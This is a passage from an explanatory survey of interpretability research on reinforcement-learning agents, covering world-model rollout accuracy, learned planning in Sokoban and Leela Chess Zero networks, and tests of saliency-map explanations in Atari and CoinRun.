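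The Atari100K counts weight small and large gaps equally. The new Simulus policy beat the original in three games and scored 138 in Breakout, compared with the original's 162. STORM's new policy scored zero in half of the games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800 points. A score so far below random suggests that the policy had settled into repeating useless actions, which would fit STORM's poor response to actions in Pong.

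Lu and colleagues trained each agent and each new policy only once. The spread they report is across 20 games played by the same policy, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Chance is unlikely to explain drops of more than 29 points in four of the five agents, but it could easily change the agents' ranking or some of the Atari results.

### An extra loss for the ball

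The ball may vanish because an ordinary image loss barely registers so small an object, as with MuZero's decoded screens. Lu and colleagues therefore added a loss that covers only the ball:

loss = Σₚ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ mₚ)

Here x is the real frame, x̂ is the predicted one, and m is 1 for pixels on the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the size of the ball keeps the loss from depending on that size, and the maximum prevents division by zero when there is no ball. A segmentation program located the ball in the recordings.

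To test the new loss, they trained each world model three times with it and three times without it, always on the same 100,000 recorded steps of Pong. They then trained new policies on the images that the frozen models generated. The previous test used a different setup, so the scores from the two tests are not directly comparable.

| World model | Without the ball loss | With the ball loss |
|---|---|---|
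| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The ball's behavior also improved in rollouts from DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. STORM's rollouts did not improve, presumably because its paddle does not respond to actions, and a better picture of the ball does not fix that.

The scores probably overstate the benefit. For each model, Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the ball loss and kept the one that scored best in real Pong. With either of the other two weights, DreamerV3 scored −21.0, which is worse than without the ball loss. On a second set of recordings, at least one weight again helped the same four models, but the best weight changed for three of them. The method also requires a person to know in advance which object matters. Even the best of these policies scored far below a perfect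 21.

### Measuring how far a rollout drifts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced inspection by eye with a number. Their condition for full accuracy, called equivariance, is that predicting a step and encoding its real result must give the same vector. To test it over many steps, they encode the start of a recorded episode and apply the dynamics network to the recorded actions for H steps. They then compare the predicted latent state ẑ with z, the latent state that the encoder infers from the real observations up to that moment. For the jth number in the latent state, they calculate

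R²ⱼ(H) = 1 − Σₑ(zₑⱼ − ẑₑⱼ)² / Σₑ(zₑⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²

where e runs over the episodes and z̄ⱼ is the average inferred value.

Suppose the inferred values in three episodes are 1, 2 and 3, and the predicted values are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5. The inferred values average 2, so their squared distances from that average are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. R² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

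Latent rollout consistency (LRC) is the weighted average over all the numbers in the latent state:

LRC(H) = Σⱼ Vⱼ·R²ⱼ(H) / Σⱼ Vⱼ

The weight Vⱼ is the denominator from the previous formula, which was 2 in the example. If a second latent number has inferred values of 10, 20 and 30, its weight is 200. If its R² is 0.2, LRC is (2 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.2)/202, or about 0.21. Latent numbers that vary a lot therefore dominate LRC, whether or not the policy uses them.

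A perfect model has an LRC of 100% at every horizon, but a model that discards most of the information about the game can also have a high LRC, because a nearly constant latent state is easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore used LRC together with probes.

### High rewards from inconsistent models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of world model. DreamerV3 learns from rewards and from reconstructing its observations, while TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstruction. LeWM, introduced in the *LeWorldModel* paper, learns only to predict its own latent states, and a separate planner then uses it to choose actions. The tasks were Pendulum and CartPole, in which the agent must swing a pole upright and keep it there, and Reacher, in which a two-part arm must touch a target. They trained four copies of each model on the true state and four on images, then measured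 LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Because DreamerV3's rollouts are partly random, they averaged 500 from each starting point.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even when their rollouts had a very low LRC. Models trained on images drifted faster than those trained on the true state, and their predictions were soon little better than assuming that nothing moves. The CartPole results include both kinds of mismatch:

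| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With one image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as with the true state, although its predictions after 30 steps were nearly useless. LeWM predicted well from the same input but failed the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes much longer than 30 steps, so good predictions over that period are not enough to plan the whole movement.

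For the rows with added velocities, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the models the true velocities along with the images, because probes had recovered velocities less accurately than positions, particularly from models trained on images. The models received the velocities only while encoding real observations and had to predict them during rollouts. With three images as input, the added velocities raised TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps from 30% to 81% and LeWM's from 97% to nearly 100%. DreamerV3's fell from 64% to 38%, possibly because its encoder received the velocities but the part that predicts future codes did not.

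LeWM can fail even when its input contains all the information it needs, including velocities. In another CartPole experiment, a fixed, invertible network scrambled the full true state before LeWM received it. LeWM still solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three.

### Perfect probes and failing rollouts

A probe reads a latent state that comes from a real observation, so it can't detect errors in the dynamics network. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed three cases to demonstrate this. They gave the planner a perfect model, the real CartPole simulator, and then damaged one part at a time.

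In the first case, the latent state was the true state, and they added noise to each predicted step. Probes kept an R² of 1 at every noise level because the encoding was still perfect, but LRC and reward fell together. In the second case, they also scrambled the true state reversibly. A linear probe then did poorly even without noise, while a nonlinear probe kept an R² of 1. Neither probe's score followed the decline in reward.

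In the third case, the dynamics were exact but the encoder was noisy. Small errors in the starting state grew during the rollout and LRC collapsed, although probe scores stayed high and reward could also stay high. The planner encodes a new observation before each decision, which probably keeps these errors from accumulating in actual play. A low LRC therefore does not prove that a model is useless, even for an agent that plans with it.

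### Accuracy near the agent's own play

One objection to all these tests is that a model only needs to be accurate near the agent's own play. The outside policy in Pong and the random actions in the control tasks create situations that the trained agents may rarely encounter. Lu and colleagues similarly propose that the world model may work mainly by generating variations on the agent's recent real games, while constant retraining keeps it accurate for the current policy.

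If so, performance should drop when the world model stops learning, and drop more the earlier it stops. Lu and colleagues tested this by extending training to one and a half times the normal length and freezing the world model at different points, while the policy continued to train and play real games. The table gives the final Pong scores.

| When the world model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
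|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Halfway through normal training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| Three quarters of the way through | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At the end of normal training | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

Freezing the world model ruined DreamerV3's performance and hurt DIAMOND's and TWISTER's, but improved Simulus's. Only STORM did worst when its model was frozen earliest, while DIAMOND did worse the later its model was frozen. Lu and colleagues conclude that constant retraining explains only part of the gap between agents and models.

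The last row adds some support to the objection. With a model frozen at the end of normal training, STORM's existing policy finished at 20.0 and Simulus's at 18.9. New policies trained from scratch inside such models scored −21.0 and −11.6. An experienced policy keeps providing starting points from good play, where the model is probably most accurate. But a policy that already plays well may also have little left to learn from the model.

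The objection has a limit, because the policy improves by comparing its usual actions with others. If the model is wrong about an action the agent seldom takes, training can reject a good move or encourage a bad one. When DreamerV3 collapsed with a frozen model, the policy may have kept adapting to the model's uncorrected errors, as in the Doom problem. A direct test would measure LRC for the same model on both the agent's own games and random play. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report it only for random play.

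A model that is accurate only near the agent's own play is often not enough for people who use decoded rollouts as explanations. They may want to see what would have happened if the paddle had gone down instead of up, which requires the model to predict the result of an action the agent tends to avoid. He et al. found that MuZero's model made its largest errors on such actions. If the game has a resettable simulator, it is safer to return to the saved position, play the other move, and check the imagined frames against the real ones.

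## Plans inside networks that do not search

AlphaZero and MuZero plan with a search procedure that programmers wrote, which stores the plan in a tree that people can read. Some networks have neither a search procedure nor a trained dynamics network, yet they play as though they think several moves ahead. Any plans they make must be in their activations. Researchers have looked for such plans mainly in two networks, one that plays Sokoban and one that plays chess.

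### An agent that benefits from standing still

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable, sometimes many moves before the player notices.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a model-free agent on 900,000 generated levels. They called its network the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that most later studies use, each of three layers keeps a set of 32 numbers for every square and updates them from the numbers at that square and its neighbors. The layers also receive a summary of the whole board, which lets distant squares affect each other quickly. The network runs through its three layers three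 times before each move:

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Here s is the memory, i is the encoded observation, and f is one pass through the three layers, called a tick. A small network at the end turns the memory into action probabilities and a value. Neither the design nor the training requires the memory to contain a plan.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior. They expected a planning agent to handle new situations, learn from limited data and play better when given more time. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent built to imagine futures with a learned model. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

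To test the effect of extra computing time, they forced the agent to stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level. This improved its results by about 5% on the medium levels, which a weaker agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. Since the screen doesn't change while the agent stands still, the improvement must come from the extra computation. But that computation need not be planning, because applying a set of rules of thumb might also take several passes through the network.

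### Two concepts for every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. For them, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained their own DRC and guessed that it would store its plans square by square, using two concepts:

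- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box is two squares to the left of a target and the agent will push it straight there. The second concept is then "right" for the box's square and the square between box and target. After the first push, the value for the square the box has left becomes "never", unless another box will cross that square later. The labels depend on the agent's later actions, so researchers can assign them only after the episode ends.

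Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a square's labels from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe could be correct most of the time by always predicting "never". They therefore scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five labels. A label's F1 score is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with that label and is usually correct when it predicts that label. A probe that always predicts "never" scores 0 on the other four labels, so its macro F1 can't exceed 0.2.

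At every layer, probes on the agent's memory scored far higher than probes on the raw observation. Letting the probes also read the eight surrounding squares greatly improved those on the raw observation but barely improved those on the memory. The agent therefore seems to store its plan for a square at that square, where a probe with only 160 weights can read it.

### How the decoded plan changes

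Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes one is missing. Redrawing them after successive ticks and steps showed how the routes formed. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious but impossible route, then shifted to a longer one. In another, a box's route switched to a different target.

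Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search and interpret the revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. The examples are suggestive, but they don't show why an arrow changed. The network may have evaluated a plan and rejected it, or its computation may simply have been converging on an answer.

A measurement over 1,000 episodes gives firmer evidence of gradual improvement. The agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and macro F1 rose over those ticks for both concepts. Because the labels come from the agent's later moves, the rise means the decoded plan was getting closer to the one the agent eventually carried out. The additional levels the agent solved after waiting are evidence that the later plan was also better, which the rise in F1 doesn't show by itself.

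### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can take either of two paths to the boxes. In Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one box to a target along either of two routes. Without interference, the agent takes the shorter option.

The intervention changes the memory at selected squares:

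g′ = g + w

Here g is the set of 32 numbers at a square and w contains the probe's weights for one label. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a test as a success only when the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length. They ran each test on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

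| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Zhang's intervention on IRIS had no random-vector control. Such a control is needed because random vectors often worked about 30% of the time, though results varied widely between sets of vectors. Disrupting the short route is therefore sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The probe weights still did much better in most cases. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which suggests that the intervention changed the plan as well as the next move.

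They also compared versions of the agent saved during its first 50 million training steps. The more accurately probes could read the two concepts, the more the agent gained from standing still. This correlation is weaker evidence, since both could increase just because the network was getting better at Sokoban.

### A stricter test on hard levels

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested similar probes on hard levels, where greedy play fails. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86% and predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

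They also used a more precise intervention. Let h be the activations and p a probe's weights for one direction. If the weighted sum h·p is below a chosen level α, the intervention makes the smallest change that raises it to α:

h′ = h + p·max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

With h = (1, 0.5) and p = (3, 4), for example, the sum is 5. To raise it to 30, the formula adds (3, 4) to h, and the new sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × 4.5 = 30. The researchers also set the sums for the other directions to zero.

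This changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The failures often involved pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. The success rate rose to 83% when a case counted as a success if any of the possible alternative directions worked. For the agent's own direction, the two rates were 7% and 21%.

That is far below the 90% or more in the Agent-Shortcut levels, but the two tests were very different. Bush and colleagues marked out a whole route in simple levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square in difficult ones. The other squares still held the old plan in memory, which may have counteracted the change. Both studies found that the plan for the boxes affects play. It is less clear how much the agent's stored path matters when the agent is pushing boxes.

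The decoded plans also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which can look like a mistake because every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan was unusually poor when such a circle began, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at similar moments in other episodes. The plan also improved faster during the circles. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to compute.

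Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. They found strong evidence of a plan but very little of search. The decoded plan sometimes changed during a level, which suggests that the network considers more than one, but they found no sign that it holds several plans at once and chooses among them. They also couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and extra time did not help more on levels where a standard search program needed more work. They had low confidence in this negative result because the network might search in a way their tests missed. Under their definition, paths growing from both ends are not enough to count as search.

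### Plans in individual channels

Probes combine many activations, so they may include some that correlate with the plan without being part of it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the activations of the DRC network from the 2024 study one channel at a time. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers per square, one per channel, and the researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand.

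| Group | Channels | What they store |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in one particular direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The action the agent is about to take |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, with some boxes and the agent |
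| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

The first three groups are the path channels. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. A person can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

Short-term path channels are most accurate for the next 10 steps, and long-term ones for later steps. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square at different times and in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second box's direction until the first box has passed, and the network then transfers that direction to a short-term channel.

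### How a path grows

The network extends paths with convolution kernels, small grids of weights that determine how activity at one square affects the squares around it. It applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a row and a target is in column 6. To bring the box there, the agent must push it right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In an idealized version, activity in the "box right" channel begins at the box in column 2 and next to the target in column 5. One kernel extends it forward from column 2 to column 3, and another extends it backward from column 5 to column 4, which completes the path.

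Other kernels connect different directions, for instance by passing activity from a "right" channel to a "down" channel at the next square. These kernels are weaker than the ones for straight paths, so the network tends to plan a turn only when a path can't continue straight.

Targets and obstacles add negative numbers, which stop a path from extending too far. If a path hits a wall, the kernels that built it also carry the negative numbers back along it and erase its last few steps. Another path can then take over. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

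When two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other until only the more active one remains active. The researchers tested this with a box that could reach its target equally well by going right and then down or down and then right. Both paths were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon shut off the other. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both paths stayed active. Long-term channels are not involved in this suppression, which lets the network keep plans for later.

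Together, the kernels form part of an implicit world model. They encode where a box ends up after a push and that walls block it. The network does not encode a path's length in a comparable way. It usually selects short paths because they connect a box to its target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

Some researchers liken the competition between paths to a comparison of values, and describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. That description depends on a broad definition of pursuing a goal. The competition selects a path, but the path with the stronger activity is not necessarily the one that earns more reward.

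### Tests of the path-channel account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by erasing the state that selected channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute it from the current observation. Erasing it in all 59 path channels lowered the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

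Changing the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86% of cases, slightly more than the 83% achieved earlier with a probe. The improvement was much larger for the agent-movement channels, from 21% to 53%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to steps on which the agent was pushing a box, when these channels have little influence. Changing the next-action channels worked almost every time, but this result is less informative because those channels are close to the output.

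The account also suggested a way to improve the network. On boards much larger than the 10 × 10 training levels, long paths tend to fade before they are complete. Multiplying the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4 made longer paths stable and let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level. One solved level doesn't show that the change works in general, but someone with only a list of probe scores would have been unlikely to think of trying it.

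The researchers found the same kinds of channels, kernels and competition in four other networks they trained. Their description still leaves 21 channels unexplained, and many real kernels only approximate the idealized pattern.

### Leela's policy network without search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free chess engine, normally uses Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. Its network learned its policy by imitating the results of such searches, so it may have learned to look ahead or to recognize patterns that usually lead to the same moves.

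Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this policy network with search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. It picks each move in a single pass and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They count each player's turn separately, so the knight move is the first move and the checkmate is the third. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect that choice.

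### Activation patching

Jenner and colleagues looked for that information with activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, so that the correct move no longer works. Run the network on this corrupted position and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original position again, but at one layer, replace the vector for one square with the saved vector for that square.
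4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see how much the probability of the correct move falls.

The researchers measured the fall in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A large fall means that the replaced vector contained information the choice depended on. For example, a fall of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50%, which has log odds of 0, to about 13%.

If the corrupted position looked bad to any chess player, patching would affect many kinds of computation. Jenner and colleagues therefore picked changes to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker version of the network. Such changes are more likely to isolate whatever Leela does beyond simple pattern recognition.

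In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the square where the two positions differed. In the middle layers, it had a large effect at the destination of the third move, which is h4 in the example. In the last layers, it had the largest effect at the destination of the first move. At layer 10, replacing the vector for the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

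They traced some of this information to one attention head in layer 12, L12H12, which often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Blocking this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. They also found heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In longer puzzles, they blocked information leaving the third move's destination through the heads matching the piece that had moved there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, which suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what the piece could do next.

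### A probe for the move two turns ahead

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that compares pairs of squares, much as an attention head does. Given the destination x of the first move, it assigns every square y the score

(U·h_y)·(V·h_x) + c

where h_x and h_y are the network's vectors for the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. The square with the highest score is the predicted destination of the third move. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. On an untrained copy of Leela it was right only 15% of the time, so the probe could not have worked out the answer by itself.

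Jenner and colleagues obtained these results on 22,500 puzzles selected from 900,000 on Lichess, mainly by removing those that the weaker network could solve. They also removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong, because there would be no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in them. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The study shows that Leela can look ahead in difficult tactical positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

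### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The evidence weakened for the later moves. A probe on Leela still found the seventh move's destination more often than a probe on a random network, but not reliably. The seventh move appears to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

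Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In type 112, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on a different one, as in the example with the knight. In type 123, all three land on different squares. L12H12 was very important in type 112, especially when the line ended in checkmate, but no single head had much effect in type 123. The head therefore seems to be used for particular tactical patterns, and different parts of the network may handle other kinds of look-ahead.

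Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per puzzle. To look for alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each, with each move starting a separate line. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests the network represents future moves from both lines. It does not show how the network compares them, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one of the two leading moves tends to favor the other. Cruz does not claim to have settled whether Leela plans or recognizes sophisticated patterns.

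### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report many positions where Leela has found a winning line but doesn't play its first move. They used the logit lens to see which move the network would choose if its computation stopped early. For each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs moves.

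In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some middle or late layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner's criteria for difficulty, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. The researchers kept only those in which the network would find the rest of the winning line when given its first move.

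A middle layer could also produce the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar, though somewhat weaker, results. Patching the third move's destination square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and blocking the same connection in L12H12 often lowered the log odds of the correct move. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Leela was apparently looking ahead along the winning line in these positions, even though it then played a different move.

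### What overrides the look-ahead

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move, one without a check or capture. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. For each layer, they calculated how much its choice of moves would change a chess concept on average:

Σ π(m)·[c(s′) − c(s)]

The sum runs over all legal moves m, where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to m, and c(s) and c(s′) are Stockfish's scores for the concept before and after the move. If a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 5, the result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. Early and middle layers tended to favor attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to the safety of Leela's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

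The researchers then adjusted the activations at layer 13 to make the network less responsive to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random adjustments produced, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had solved before.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but the adjustment may do more than stop the network from overriding correct moves it has already found. With the adjustment, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles in which no layer had found the correct move. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so shifting the network toward riskier moves could improve its score even on puzzles it had not already solved internally. Sandmann and colleagues do not know exactly how the network implements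 the preference, and they tested its causes in only one Leela network.

On the forgotten puzzles, the search used to produce Leela's training data gave 93% of its visits to the correct move on average. This rules out the explanation that Leela's policy, which learned to match the results of search, chose quiet moves because search would have preferred them too. Training would have rewarded the correct moves if these positions had come up. The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games but hurts in rare positions that call for a sacrifice.

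A forgotten puzzle can mislead anyone reading Leela's activations. A probe might correctly identify the winning third move, and patching might confirm that the network uses this information, but the winning line would still be an unfaithful explanation of the quiet move that Leela plays. Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only puzzles that Leela solved, but a person analyzing a new position doesn't know in advance whether the look-ahead will determine Leela's move.

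Finding a planning circuit, even one that affects the output, therefore doesn't show when it determines the move. Researchers have to repeat the test in each position of interest, disrupting the circuit and checking whether the chosen move changes. In a forgotten puzzle, blocking the connection in L12H12 can make the winning move even less likely, but Leela would not have played that move even with the connection intact.

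## Changing the input to find what drives a value or an action

Probing and patching require access to a network's activations. Researchers can run a simpler experiment by changing only the input and recording how the agent's value estimate or action probabilities respond. If the output changes, it must depend on what they altered, at least in that situation. It is difficult to make changes that correspond to real differences in the game and to avoid reading too much into the response.

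### Heat maps from blurred screens

Each heat map in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* combines the results of many small experiments on a single frame. Each experiment blurs one patch of the screen:

I′ = (1 − M)·I + M·B

Here I is the frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is largest at the center of the patch and fades to 0 around it. If the patch contains the ball, the ball becomes a smear and the agent has less information about its position. The saliency of the patch is

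S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of logits, the scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Suppose the logits for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball makes all three equal to 1. The saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1, and the probability of "up" falls from 67% to 33%. A second map uses the squared change in the value estimate instead.

Squaring removes the sign, so the value map can't show whether a patch raised or lowered the estimate. The policy map can also be bright where the policy doesn't change. If a blur raises all three logits by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. The researchers used logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities did.

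The researchers who made the Pong maps described earlier also studied agents for Space Invaders and Breakout. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, which they interpreted as aiming. In Breakout, agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces behind the wall. The value map lit up at the tunnel's location within a few frames and stayed bright there, which they took as the start of a "tunneling mode".

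The best evidence for the method comes from agents known to depend on a particular part of the input. The researchers trained networks to imitate an expert and added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control networks received random pixels instead. The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but the heat maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. A heat map can therefore locate a part of the input that matters. Inferring from it that an agent aims or tunnels is a further step, which this experiment didn't test.

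### Testing the stories told from heat maps

Researchers have often taken that step without checking it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence, and in one case that evidence was more saliency maps from other runs.

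Atrey and colleagues argue that changing pixels is a poor way to test such explanations. A blurred patch doesn't correspond to any state of the game, so the network may respond to it unpredictably. They instead used versions of Atari games that let them change the game state and redraw the screen from it. Even these changes can alter too much, since teleporting the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. The most informative changes preserve the concept under test, for example by moving a tunnel sideways without changing its shape.

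They trained one agent on Breakout and another on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, and tested three stories suggested by the maps.

The first claim was that the Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. Salience therefore depended heavily on location, and the claim didn't hold in general. The agent might still aim at tunnels in familiar places. A more direct test would measure where it sends the ball after the tunnel moves.

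In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, so it did depend on the score. But the amount of reward lost varied between the changes while the score's saliency hardly did, and the correlation between the shift in saliency and the shift in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps were therefore right about the score's relevance but almost no help in predicting how much each change would reduce reward.

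The third explanation, which had seemed obvious from the saliency maps, was that the Amidar agent attends more to enemies as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found little relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but it nearly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemy themselves.

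The earlier readings of Pong and Space Invaders concerned different agents, so these tests don't refute them. The tests do support a narrower use of heat maps, as a source of ideas to test. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, for example, heat maps of weak Ms. Pac-Man agents showed little response to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received no penalty for being caught.

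### Blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started with a heat map and then edited the network. Their agent plays CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past enemies and spinning buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward, so the value function estimates the discounted probability of finishing the level. The agent has no memory and acts on one frame at a time.

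They divided each value estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. For activations a, with F computing the value from them, the contribution of activation i is

cᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

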